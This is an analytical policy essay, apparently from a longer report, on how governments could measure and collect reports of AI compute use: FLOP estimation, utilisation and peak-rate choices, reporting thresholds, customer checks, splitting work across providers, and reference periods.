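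Estimates of the compute a model needs also vary, because the usual shortcut counts only the multiplications that involve the model's parameters. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), which is about checking a model's outputs by recalculating a random sample, uses this formula. It omits the multiplications that compare each token with the tokens before it, and their share of the total grows with the length of the text. For a hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192, the omitted compute is about 6 per cent of the formula's total for texts of 6,000 tokens. For texts of 100,000 tokens it is over 90 per cent, so the true figure is almost double the estimate.

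If a government asks how much compute went into one model, it must also decide which earlier jobs count toward that model. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which proposes secure hardware that would keep a running count of operations, describes how a developer could "launder" FLOP by doing part of the work elsewhere and importing the results as outside data. A report of all the work a provider's chips did is less vulnerable to this, because it includes the earlier job no matter which model benefited, as long as that job ran on the same provider's chips.

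### What utilisation to expect

Heim and colleagues describe two ways to estimate a customer's compute. A theoretical estimate takes the chips and hours from the billing system and assumes an average utilisation. An empirical estimate uses readings from hardware such as performance counters, which are circuits on the chip that count the instructions it executes. Some providers already collect readings like these, although they may need the chip maker's software to do so.

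"GPU utilisation" in Nvidia's standard monitoring tool is the share of time the chip was running any program, not the share of its peak rate it achieved. A chip can show 95 per cent utilisation while achieving 40 per cent of its peak rate, so a provider that used 95 per cent in the formula would calculate more than twice the correct amount of compute.

Where there are no usable readings, Avellar and Grunewald allow a default utilisation, but they do not propose a value. Heim and colleagues assumed 34 per cent when they estimated that a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days. Published figures for large training runs are in the same region:

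- Google's PaLM, as above, reached 46 per cent by the model measure in 2022.
- Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent for the largest Llama 3 model in 2024, on up to 16,000 H100s.
- DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in December 2024 that the main training of its V3 model took 2.66 million accelerator-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. The model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the six-operations rule that is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 35 per cent of the chips' 16-bit peak.

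All of these results come from developers who tuned the runs carefully and chose to publish them. Smaller or less carefully tuned jobs probably perform worse, and newer chips may perform differently.

Serving a finished model to users tends to use much less of the peak rate. The chip first processes the user's whole prompt in one go ("prefilling"), then produces the answer one token at a time ("decoding"). Prefilling keeps the calculating circuits fairly busy, as Scher and Thiergart explain, but during decoding the circuits mostly wait for data from memory.

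A rough calculation shows how much serving users together can raise the number of operations a chip does per second. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second but can read only about 3 × 10¹² bytes per second from its memory. Each 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes and requires two operations per token. Decoding for a single user therefore can't exceed about 3 × 10¹² operations per second, or 0.3 per cent of the peak. When the chip serves 100 users together, it can read each parameter once and use it for all of them, which raises the ceiling to about 30 per cent.

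DeepSeek also published a day's figures for its serving system in early 2025. The system used about 1,800 H800s on average and processed about 434 billion tokens in 24 hours, excluding prompt text whose intermediate results the company had already stored. At two operations per active parameter for each token, that comes to about 21 per cent of the chips' 16-bit peak. If a government applied a 40 per cent default to a system like this, its estimate would be nearly twice the true figure. The default would also miss changes over time. If a provider moved its chips from training to serving, it would report the same compute as before even though the chips did fewer calculations.

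A separate default for each type of job would help, but the provider would have to know which type each job is. A customer could slow down a training run until it looked like serving, so low utilisation does not prove that a job is serving. Scher and Thiergart suggest that this slowdown might add about 20 per cent to the cost of the run, which a government trying to hide it could afford. Baker and colleagues list setting the right default among the open problems in verification, because nobody has a dependable way to estimate the best utilisation a given workload could reach on a given cluster.

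The other fallback is to estimate compute from power draw. Heim and colleagues caution that power draw is not simply proportional to the number of calculations, and that moving data also uses energy, so a provider would have to calibrate the relationship between power and compute for each type of chip.

Any utilisation figure, whatever its source, has to cover the same period as the time it is multiplied by. If the customer in the 90-day example ran jobs for only 80 per cent of the rental and reached 40 per cent of peak during them, the correct total would be 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Multiplying 40 per cent by all the billed time would overstate it as 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

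### Which peak rate?

An H100 has a peak rate of about 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. Both rates double for sparse calculation, which requires two out of every four parameters to be zero. Large training runs rarely meet this condition, but Nvidia's H100 data sheet lists the sparse rates and mentions the condition in a footnote. Someone who looks up the chip's 16-bit speed there will therefore find a number that is twice the applicable peak rate for most jobs.

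The choice of peak rate doesn't matter if the provider uses it consistently. Forty per cent of the ordinary peak is the same amount of work as 20 per cent of the sparse peak. But the compute figure will be wrong if an engineer measures utilisation against one rate and a colleague in the reporting department multiplies it by another. This could easily happen with a training run like DeepSeek's, which did most of the heavy calculation in 8-bit numbers. Its utilisation was 35 per cent of the 16-bit peak, or 17 per cent of the 8-bit peak, and multiplying the 35 per cent by the 8-bit peak would double the result.

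Heim and colleagues are specialists, but they do not give the peak rate behind their estimate of 60,000 H100s. Their other numbers imply a peak of about 6.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip, well below the usual 16-bit figure. With the usual figure, the same chips would have done almost 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in the 90 days.

Most providers run several generations of chips at once. A provider should apply the formula to each chip type and add the results, using a separate utilisation for each type if it has one. Averaging the peak rates gives the wrong total when customers use some types more than others. Suppose a provider has 5,000 old accelerators with a peak of 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and 5,000 new ones with a peak of 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. In one month it bills 1 million hours on the old chips and 3 million on the new. Calculating each type separately gives 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP before adjusting for utilisation. Multiplying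 the average peak rate by the total of 4 million hours gives only 1.7 × 10²⁵, because the average weights both types equally even though customers used the faster chips more.

### What 12 million TPP means in FLOP

The American limit on remote access is expressed in TPP, which converts easily into FLOP/s. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, TPP is defined in a technical note to the export-control categories for advanced chips. The note settles two of the questions above by using the ordinary rate instead of the sparse one, and by counting a multiplication and addition together as two operations.

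Dividing TPP by the bit length gives trillions of operations per second. At 16 bits, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The number of chips this represents depends on the generation:

| Nvidia chip | 16-bit peak, trillions of operations per second | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 4,992 | About 2,400 |
| H100 (2022) | 989 | 15,824 | About 760 |
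| B200 (2024) | About 2,250 | About 36,000 | About 330 |

The 750 H100s that The Vanguard USA cited are the same quantity with the chip's TPP rounded up to 16,000.

Because the limit is on capacity, the work done under it in a year can vary widely. A company exactly at the limit would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year if it ran its chips at 40 per cent utilisation with 16-bit numbers, and 2.4 × 10²⁴ at 10 per cent. If it used the same chips with 8-bit numbers and still reached 40 per cent of the higher peak, it would perform 1.9 × 10²⁵, almost twice the EU's threshold for a single model. Running the chips for two years at 40 per cent with 16-bit numbers would give the same total.

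A cap on total compute would have to be set in FLOP over a stated period, and Avellar and Grunewald's calculation is for rules of this kind. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers estimate both the total and the rate of computation. A developer could stay below a FLOP threshold at each provider by training part of a model with one and continuing with another, but its rate of computation would still show that it had access to a very large cluster.

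### What a reporting form has to settle

If a government asks only for "compute used, in FLOP", each company has to make these choices for itself. The following definitions would make the answers comparable. They are suggestions based on the problems above, and no government has adopted them as a set.

| Item | Workable definition |
|---|---|
| Accelerator | One physical chip package. Software counts can differ: AMD's MI250X shows up as two GPUs |
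| Active time | All hours allocated to a user, including idle hours and jobs that crashed |
| Peak rate | The ordinary 16-bit rate, from one official list |
| Operations | Those the hardware performed, in whole-number formats as well as floating-point ones |
| Utilisation | The average over all allocated hours, marked as measured or assumed |
| Users | Outside customers and the provider's own teams, listed separately |

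Some companies serve models using 8-bit integers, and a count of only floating-point operations would leave that work out. The 2024 US proposal covered both integer and floating-point operations.

Avellar and Grunewald would have providers convert their chip records to FLOP and submit a figure for each customer twice a year, with the billing and utilisation records behind it. A government would probably do better to collect accelerator-hours by chip type and convert them itself. Providers already hold these hours, and Heim and colleagues judge that customers would find such billing data very difficult or impossible to falsify. Auditors can also check hours against invoices, which they cannot do with a utilisation figure. Officials would apply the same peak rates and defaults to every company, so no company could lower its total by assuming 30 per cent utilisation where a competitor assumed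 50. They could also recalculate earlier years when better evidence arrived.

For some purposes the government would not need a utilisation figure. Performing 10²⁵ operations takes at least 1.4 million H100-hours, even at the full 8-bit rate. A customer that used fewer hours with a provider cannot have completed a run of that size on that provider's H100s alone.

A default utilisation rate can be badly wrong for a particular provider. If half of a provider's chip hours went to training at 40 per cent utilisation and half to serving at 20 per cent, its average would be 30 per cent, and a 40 per cent default would overstate its compute by a third. Asking providers to report training and serving hours separately would remove most of that error. Those with reliable counters could report measured utilisation in a separate column, along with the peak rate they measured it against. For chips that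 a company designs for its own use, the government would also have to get the peak rate from the company, since there may be no public specification.

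## Setting the size threshold: who has to report

Governments usually exempt small companies from reporting, so they need to set a size threshold based on capacity, use or power, above which a company has to report. With a lower threshold, officials see more of the market, but more companies have to report. Before choosing the number, a government has to decide whether to measure a whole company, a site, a cluster, a customer or a single training run.

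### What each kind of threshold misses

| Threshold applies to | What officials learn | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Each large provider's total capacity or use | Small providers, and who the customers are |
| Site | Where the large installations are | Companies that spread their chips over many small sites |
| Cluster | Where someone could run a very large job | Several clusters just under the threshold, and chips on slower networks |
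| Customer | Who rents a lot of compute | Customers who split their work among providers, and the provider's own teams unless they count as customers |
| Training run | Which models took the most compute to train | Experiments, small runs and the running of finished models |

Suppose a hypothetical provider has 40,000 accelerators, each with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, split equally among 20 unconnected sites, and rents 100 to each of 400 customers. At 40 per cent utilisation, the chips perform about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, fifty times the EU's threshold for a single model. Yet each site would draw only about 2.5 MW if the chips were H100s, far below the 50 MW threshold in the US bill on data centres. Each site's cluster has a fiftieth of the peak rate that the US proposed as a cluster threshold in 2024, and no customer can use more than about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the year. Only a threshold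 on the company's total compute would cover this provider, so a government that wants national statistics should probably start with that kind of threshold.

A threshold on customers or training runs is more useful to a government looking for dangerous models, because it leads officials to a particular developer. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate training compute before a run and others can verify it afterwards. They recommend using the threshold as a filter that prompts closer examination, since compute is an imprecise guide to how harmful a model may be.

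A customer's total compute use could also be two to four times the compute in its final training run, because developers revise a model repeatedly during development (Egan and Heim, 2023, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*). A developer could therefore reach a customer threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP with a final run of 2.5 × 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Any threshold based on FLOP will miss some risks. Ansari notes that a developer can get a capable model without a large training run by letting the model compute for longer each time it answers, training it on the outputs of a stronger model, or fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further for a particular purpose. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute, so adapting a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would usually take under 10²³ FLOP. Egan and Heim acknowledge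 that some specialised models that raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons also need little compute. But they argue against lowering the threshold to cover every AI model, because officials would get more information than they could use and industry would face a heavy burden.

### Cut-off sampling

Statistical agencies often measure industries in which a few companies do most of the business. One method is cut-off sampling, in which the agency surveys only the companies above a certain size and estimates the rest. According to a textbook cited in *Small area estimation methods under cut-off sampling*, agencies typically use it when the quantity being measured is very unevenly distributed and they have no reliable list of the small units. Both conditions seem to hold for compute. According to *Cut-off sampling and estimation*, a paper with results from Swedish business statistics,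 the method spares small companies from filling in forms but requires the agency to make assumptions about them.

Those assumptions are the method's weak point. In an ordinary random sample, every company has some chance of selection, which lets statisticians calculate how far off the result is likely to be. Under a cut-off, small companies have no chance of selection. Bee, Benedetti and Espa note in *A framework for cut-off sampling in business survey design* that many statisticians consider the method's theoretical basis weak for this reason. Guadarrama, Molina and Tillé (2018) warn that estimates that ignore the cut-off can be severely biased if the excluded units differ from the surveyed ones.

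The EU uses this method for trade between its members. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, a company has to report its trade in goods with other member states only if the annual value exceeds an "exemption threshold". EU law originally required each country to set its threshold so that the reports covered at least 97 per cent of its trade by value. By 2014 legislators had lowered the target to 93 per cent for goods received but kept it at 97 per cent for goods sent. Thresholds could therefore differ between countries and change over time, as long as the reports met these targets.

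The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1982/2004* (2004) also made countries report their threshold, its coverage rate, and the method they used to estimate trade below it. A country could calculate its coverage because even exempt companies declared their trade on VAT returns. Governments have no equivalent of a VAT return for compute. Records of chip deliveries may come closest, but they measure capacity rather than use.

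#### A market with ten providers

In a hypothetical country, ten companies provide all the compute, with shares of 30, 22, 15, 10, 6, 5, 4, 3, 3 and 2 per cent. If the government sets the threshold at a 10 per cent share, four companies report, covering 77 per cent of the compute. At 5 per cent, six companies report, covering 88 per cent. The EU's original target of 97 per cent would require reports from nine of the ten.

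Say the country used 100 units of compute in the first year. The four reporters declare 77 units, and the statistical agency divides by 0.77 to get the correct total. In the second year the reporters' use grows by 50 per cent, to 115.5 units, while the other six companies double theirs from 23 units to 46. The true total is now 161.5, and the reporters' coverage has fallen to about 72 per cent. If the agency still divides by 0.77, it gets 150 units, which is about 7 per cent too low.

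The agency would also understate growth, announcing 50 per cent when the real figure was almost 62, because its estimate does not account for small companies' increased share. If six companies reported and growth were the same, using the old ratio of 88 per cent would give a total about 3 per cent too low.

The error can also go the other way. In Epoch AI's series, for example, the five largest owners' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63 to 71 per cent. Anyone who still divided those owners' compute by 63 per cent at the end of 2025 would have overstated the world total by about 13 per cent.

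An agency can limit this error by occasionally surveying every company, or by requesting reports from a random sample of mid-sized companies each year. In the example, a report from any one of the six smaller companies would have revealed the doubling. Real companies grow at different rates, so one report would not be enough, but even a few could show that the old ratio no longer holds.

### Which chips count towards the threshold

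A company just above a threshold could avoid reporting by splitting its chips between two subsidiaries. A rule can prevent this by treating a parent and the companies it controls as one company. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule did this for its worldwide capacity figure.

The government then has to define control. US rules against money laundering, which Egan and Heim use as a model, treat a person as a "beneficial owner" if they own at least 25 per cent of a company or have substantial control over it. That test is sensible for finding out who is behind a customer, but it would work badly for adding up capacity, because four shareholders with 25 per cent each would all have to count the same chips. A majority ownership test would avoid this double counting, and the company that operates the machines would report for any joint venture that has no majority owner.

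If a threshold applies to sites or clusters, the government also has to decide when two buildings count as one. The remote-access rule of November 2026 does this by defining linked data centres, and the US bill refers to connected groups. A company threshold doesn't need such a definition because it includes all of the company's sites.

Leasing can change which company has to report. Suppose companies with at least 7,000 accelerators must report. Company A owns 10,000 and leases 4,000 of them to company B, which owns another 3,000 and rents out all 7,000. If the rule counts only the chips a company owns, A must report and B is exempt. If it counts only the chips a company operates for itself or its own customers, A has 6,000 and is exempt, while B has 7,000 and must report.

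The safest rule for deciding who reports is to count all the chips a company owns or leases from others. Both companies then have to file. The 4,000 leased chips count twice in this test, which does no harm as long as each company lists them separately and the agency can remove the duplicate from the national total.

Resellers raise a similar problem for customer thresholds. A provider may count a reseller's hundreds of small customers as one large customer, or may not know that several resellers serve the same developer. The customer-identity rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would have covered resellers as well as cloud companies, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. It would also have required cloud companies to take steps to identify the beneficial owners behind each account.

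### Egan and Heim's warning system

Egan and Heim propose that the US government require compute providers to run "know your customer" checks, like those banks run, on their largest customers. The checks would apply to customers whose total operations exceed a threshold, and providers could calculate each customer's total from billed chip-hours. The initial threshold would be roughly the compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models when the paper appeared in 2023.

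The provider would keep a running total of each customer's compute use, with warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. If it had not verified a customer's identity and owners by the time the customer reached the threshold, it would have to cut off access. It would also ask for the general purpose of the work and for details of anyone the customer was subletting compute to. The provider would report only customers that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government, so most customers' details would stay with the provider. The profile might include unclear funding, links to a country of concern, or a request for far more compute than today's leading models need.

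The larger the cluster, the less time the warnings would give the provider. With a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, accelerators with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 40 per cent utilisation, a customer reaches the threshold after about 6.9 million accelerator-hours. The warnings, at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, come after about 3.5 million and 5.6 million accelerator-hours. A customer with 10,000 accelerators reaches 80 per cent after 23 days, and the provider then has about six days to finish its checks. If the customer has 100,000 accelerators, the provider has about 14 hours after the second warning.

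Egan and Heim expect that providers would usually know about such a customer much earlier, because orders for thousands of accelerators cost tens of millions of dollars and normally involve negotiations with a sales team. They also expect most customers to be far below or far above the threshold, so few would cross it by accident. This seems plausible for customers training frontier models, but it is less clear for companies that run finished models for a growing number of users, a kind of compute use that Egan and Heim don't cover.

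The scheme remains a proposal. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, wrote in June that US cloud providers had no binding duty to verify customer information or share it with the government. The November rule has since required some checks on customers of foreign data centres, to enforce export controls.

### Splitting work among providers

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. Some customers have long avoided these reports by spreading their money over several accounts or days, a practice called "structuring" that is now a crime under US law. The term also applies when a developer divides a large computing job into pieces that each stay below a reporting threshold.

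Suppose a developer needs 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the threshold is 10²⁵. It could buy a quarter of the compute from each of four providers, reaching 75 per cent of the threshold at each. Every provider would see the 50 per cent warning, but none would see the 80 per cent warning or have to complete the checks it triggers. If the providers compared their 50 per cent warnings, they would know that the developer had used at least 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. To stay below 50 per cent at every provider, the developer would need at least seven of them.

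A developer who splits a training run may lose time and money, because training works best on one large cluster with fast connections between the chips. Running a finished model is much easier to divide, because separate copies do not need to communicate while they answer users. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, by Seferis and Fist, examines different forms of structuring and proposes a way to detect them, based on assumptions about what cloud providers can do. The paper concludes that detection is likely feasible, but the question remains unsettled.

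A government that only wants the national total can mostly ignore splitting. The four providers above would each report all their accelerator-hours, so the sum would be correct however many customers had divided their work. Use would go unreported only if customers moved to providers below the company threshold.

#### Should providers share information?

Egan and Heim, like Avellar and Grunewald, recommend that providers share information to detect splitting. Avellar and Grunewald compare this to the way American banks share signs of fraud to spot patterns that no single bank would notice. Providers would also have to look for one customer posing as several, which Egan and Heim think many already do to enforce their terms of service.

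The competition objection is that antitrust law may restrict what rival providers tell each other about their customers. Sharing this information is riskier here than in most industries because a few companies dominate the market and some compete with their own customers. Google, for example, rents accelerators to Anthropic while developing rival models. If Google could also see how much Anthropic rented from Amazon, it would learn a lot about a competitor's plans.

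In 2014, the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that a properly designed system for sharing information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Egan and Heim cite this as a precedent and recommend similar official guidance for compute providers, or a law that protects those that share information. But a list of large customers is more commercially sensitive than a list of hacking threats, so the precedent may not easily apply.

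They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names that appear on both their lists without revealing the rest. This would reduce what rivals learn, but a developer could defeat simple name-matching by using a different shell company with each provider. The lists would therefore have to include accurate information about beneficial owners. Alternatively, providers could send their lists to a government office that does the matching and tells them nothing about each other's customers.

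Reporting also raises a privacy objection, because the amount and timing of a customer's computing can reveal something about its business even though providers would not have to read its data. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in a Harvard law journal, considers whether such a scheme would breach the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches in the US. Courts give less protection to information that people have already handed to a company, so the government may be able to obtain usage records more easily than encrypted content. But a provider with no reason of its own to monitor customers might count as an agent of the government, and its monitoring as a government search. Chip-hours look less likely to raise this problem because providers already record them for billing.

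### Keeping the threshold up to date

A government can fix a threshold permanently, index it to the size of the market, require reports from a certain number of the largest companies, or set a coverage target, as the EU does for its trade statistics. The invented market shows how much the choice matters after one year in which the four largest companies grow by half and the others double.

| Rule | Reporters and coverage in year one | Reporters and coverage in year two |
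|---|---|---|
| Fixed: at least 10 units of compute | 4 companies, 77% | 6 companies, 85% |
| Indexed: at least 10% of the market | 4 companies, 77% | 3 companies, 62% |
| Rank-based: the four largest | 4 companies, 77% | 4 companies, 72% |
| Coverage target: enough of the largest to reach 75% | 4 companies, 77% | 5 companies, 79% |

The indexed threshold does worst here because the total grew faster than the fourth-largest company, whose share fell below 10 per cent. Coverage improves under the fixed threshold, though the number of reporters would keep rising as the market grew. The fixed threshold is also the easiest rule to follow, because a company can check its own records. Those records don't show whether it is the fourth or fifth largest in the country, so for a rank-based rule or a coverage target the government has to publish a list of reporters in advance.

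To draw up that list, officials need at least a rough idea of the size of companies that do not report. A sensible compromise is to publish a fixed threshold each year, using the latest estimates to choose one that should meet a coverage target.

Any reporting threshold should use a unit that accounts for the speed of the chips. If the threshold were 10,000 accelerators, a provider using B200s could have more than twice as much computing capacity as one using H100s before it had to report. A threshold in megawatts has a similar problem, because newer chips do more calculations with the same electricity.

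Thresholds meant to identify dangerous models are harder to update, because there are reasons both to raise and to lower them. Developers use more compute for their largest models every year, which would justify a higher threshold if the aim is to cover only the leading models. But better algorithms let others reach the same ability with less compute, so there is also a case for lowering it. Egan and Heim add that the threshold could rise if society became better at managing the risks.

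Keeping the threshold fixed also changes who has to report. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described 10²⁶ FLOP as above the frontier, 10²⁵ as at the frontier, and 10²⁴ as below it. It said a threshold of 10²⁴ would be the most cautious but might burden developers unnecessarily. If frontier training compute doubles every six months, as research cited by Ansari found, it grows tenfold in about 20 months. A threshold that starts at ten times the frontier would be at the frontier by then.

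California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, included a cost threshold. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the final version applied only to training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million worth of computing. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million accelerator-hours on chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At hypothetical prices of $2 and $1.40 an hour, it would cost $139 million and $97 million respectively, so a developer paying the lower price would have been exempt. As computing became cheaper, the bill would have exempted ever larger runs, even though better algorithms might have made each run more productive.

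Ansari quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who considers thresholds written into law "shortsighted" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler defend them as easy to measure and possible for outsiders to verify, but call for more research on the trends that should guide updates. Hooker's objection is a good reason to review the threshold often and not to treat everything below it as safe. It applies less to a threshold for market statistics, which is meant to cover most of the compute regardless of its use.

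Even a well-maintained threshold may only give governments more time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, concludes that export controls and similar tools can delay the spread of AI capabilities but may not stop it permanently. It argues that in the long run governments should focus less on controlling models and more on what allows them to cause harm. Compute reports would be of limited help with that, because they show who has done a lot of computing but not what people do with the results.

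### The cost for small companies

Much of the cost of reporting is the same for large and small companies, because each has to interpret the definitions, extract the records and have someone check the form. If this costs each company in the invented market $200,000 a year, the largest pays about $6,700 per unit of compute and the smallest pays $100,000. Reports from the four smallest companies would cost as much as reports from the four largest, but would add 12 percentage points of coverage instead of 77.

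US agencies have to consider these costs before they start a survey. The Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995 requires them to submit their plans to the White House budget office, including an estimate of the time that respondents will spend, according to the labour-statistics agency BLS. In *Determination of the Threshold in Cutoff Sampling Using Response Burden*, Polanec, Smith and Bavdaž (2021) weigh the cost of reporting against the coverage it provides. They applied their method to the EU's trade reports, using a survey of what those reports cost companies, and found that an agency could set a different cut-off for each industry. A government collecting compute figures could likewise set a lower threshold for companies that rent out accelerators than for universities that run their own, because the companies already keep billing records.

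Checks on customers can be far more expensive than a statistical form. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in 2022 complying with rules against financial crime. They expect their own scheme to cost much less because it would affect only a small number of customers at a few well-resourced providers. This lower cost depends on keeping the threshold high, and they acknowledge that the scheme would cover more developers as training runs grew.

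The government can also ask smaller reporters for less. The European Commission regulation of 2004 let countries collect one additional figure, the statistical value of the goods, only from companies that together made up at most 70 per cent of trade. In the invented market, the same limit would let the government ask detailed questions of the three largest companies, which together have 67 per cent. They could report accelerator-hours by chip type, with training and serving listed separately. The next three could report total hours for each chip type, and the remaining four could report once a year how many accelerators they have installed. The statistical agency could not measure the smallest companies' use from that number, but it could see whether they were growing faster than everyone else.

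## Choosing the reference period

Every compute figure also needs a reference period, which is the date or span of time it describes. This period can end long before the company files its report. AI computing capacity has grown so fast that a year-old figure can be less than half the current one.

Statisticians distinguish stocks, which have a value on a particular date, from flows, which build up over time. The number of accelerators installed on 31 March is a stock. The accelerator-hours a provider sells and the FLOP its chips perform between January and March are flows. Avellar and Grunewald match flows of FLOP to training thresholds, which a customer passes by doing enough work, and stocks in FLOP/s to caps on the capacity a customer holds.

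### Why a form needs both

Suppose two providers each sell 21.6 million accelerator-hours in a 90-day quarter. One rents out 10,000 accelerators throughout, and the other rents out 5,000 in the first half and 15,000 in the second. Their totals for the quarter are the same, but by the end of it the second provider can host a job 50 per cent larger than the first can.

A stock can also miss a large job. Suppose a customer rents 50,000 accelerators for ten days in February, each with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and running at 40 per cent utilisation. The job would use 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but lists of customers' allocations on 31 December and 31 March would not show it. The quarter's flow would include the job, but the total accelerator-hours would be the same as for about 5,600 accelerators running all quarter. A government could distinguish the two cases by also asking for each large customer's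 peak allocation during the quarter.

Officials also need the date on which each batch of new chips came online during the period, because it can determine whether a report is plausible. Suppose a provider starts a 90-day quarter with 10,000 accelerators, ends it with 20,000 and reports selling 30 million accelerator-hours. That is 139 per cent of what the opening stock could have supplied over the quarter, and 69 per cent of what the closing stock could have supplied. If the new chips came online halfway through, 32.4 million hours were available and the report is plausible, but if they came online ten days before the end, only 24 million were available and the report must be wrong.

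"Online" should mean that a chip can run jobs. A provider that counted chips on delivery would include capacity that nobody could use yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports in a note that CoreWeave's installation time fell from about three months in May 2025 to "within weeks" by the end of that year. The informal estimate of worldwide compute in operation at the end of 2025 drops from 16 million to 12 million H100-equivalents if installation takes two quarters instead of one.

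### What delay costs

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. If a provider's capacity grows at this rate, last year's figure is 40 per cent of current capacity (1 ÷ 2.5), an understatement of 60 per cent. The table also shows the result for threefold annual growth.

| Age of the figure | Understatement at 2.5-fold yearly growth | At threefold growth |
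|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 7% | 9% |
| 3 months | 20% | 24% |
| 6 months | 37% | 42% |
| 12 months | 60% | 67% |

The 2.5-fold trend is for individual machines at the top of the market, measured by their advertised peak rate. It does not have to match the growth of all AI compute. The newest estimate for the total, in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, is 2.6-fold growth in a year. Other estimates cover different quantities or years:

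| What grew | Years | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 2.5-fold | Pilz and colleagues |
| Largest single AI data centre | Since August 2024 | 3.3-fold (doubling every seven months) | Epoch AI |
| All Nvidia AI chips | Since 2019 | 2.3-fold | Epoch AI |
| All AI chips sold to date | 2025 | Threefold | Epoch AI |
| All AI chips sold to date | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 2.6-fold | Epoch AI |
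| AI chips sold each quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5-fold | Epoch AI |

The last row matches the first only by coincidence. The last row shows the growth of a flow, the new capacity sold each quarter, while the other rows show the growth of stocks. If sales grow at a steady rate for long enough, the stock eventually grows at the same rate. After a surge in sales, the stock grows faster for a while because there are many new chips relative to old ones. Quarterly sales grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown more slowly since, which is probably why the stock's growth has fallen towards 2.5-fold. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* describes a similar gap in the capacity to run AI agents. That stock grew 4.6-fold in a year while quarterly additions grew only 3.3-fold, and Epoch AI expects growth to slow.

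Total computing capacity and quarterly sales are easy to confuse. In an earlier estimate, Epoch AI wrote that "total available computing capacity" has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but it fitted that trend to quarterly sales.

Yearly totals understate the current rate of compute use even when they are filed without delay. If use grows 2.5-fold a year, the average rate during a year is about 65 per cent of the rate at the end ((1 − 1/2.5) ÷ ln 2.5). An official who divides a year's FLOP by the seconds in the year will therefore get a rate about a third below the current one. For a quarter, the average is 89 per cent of the rate at the end.

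Officials could scale old figures up to the present, but they would have to guess the growth rate. The 90 per cent interval for the 3.3-fold annual trend runs from 2.7 to 4.1. For a year-old total, the higher rate gives a result 52 per cent larger than the lower one. For a three-month-old total, the difference is only 11 per cent. Scaling is riskier for a single company, which may grow much faster than the market. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity rose from about 400,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million during 2025.

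### Training runs that cross a quarter boundary

Suppose a government wants a report on every customer that uses at least 10²⁵ FLOP in a calendar quarter. A customer trains a model from 7 March to 25 April on 10,000 accelerators, which have the same peak rate and utilisation as before and together perform about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP a day. The run uses 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in March and the same amount in April. Its total of 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP is well over the threshold, but the customer's use is below the threshold in both quarters.

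A customer could hide even more compute by training more slowly. If it stayed just under the threshold every quarter, it could put almost 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP into one model in a year. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that audits could cover only customers above a certain number of GPU-hours in a quarter, which would leave the same gap.

| How the FLOP are added up | When the invented run reaches 10²⁵ FLOP | Main weakness |
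|---|---|---|
| By calendar quarter | Never | Splits runs at the boundary |
| Over the previous twelve months, updated daily | 4 April | Combines unrelated jobs and misses very slow runs |
| From the start of each run | 4 April | Someone has to decide which jobs belong to the run |

A provider can easily calculate a rolling twelve-month total because it doesn't need to know what the customer is doing. But a customer that uses 10²⁴ FLOP a month to answer users' questions would reach the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold after ten months without training anything. The rolling total can also miss a training run that lasts more than a year. A company exactly at the American remote-access limit performs about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year at 40 per cent utilisation and 16-bit precision. A training run at that rate would pass the threshold in its thirteenth month, but no twelve-month total would reach it.

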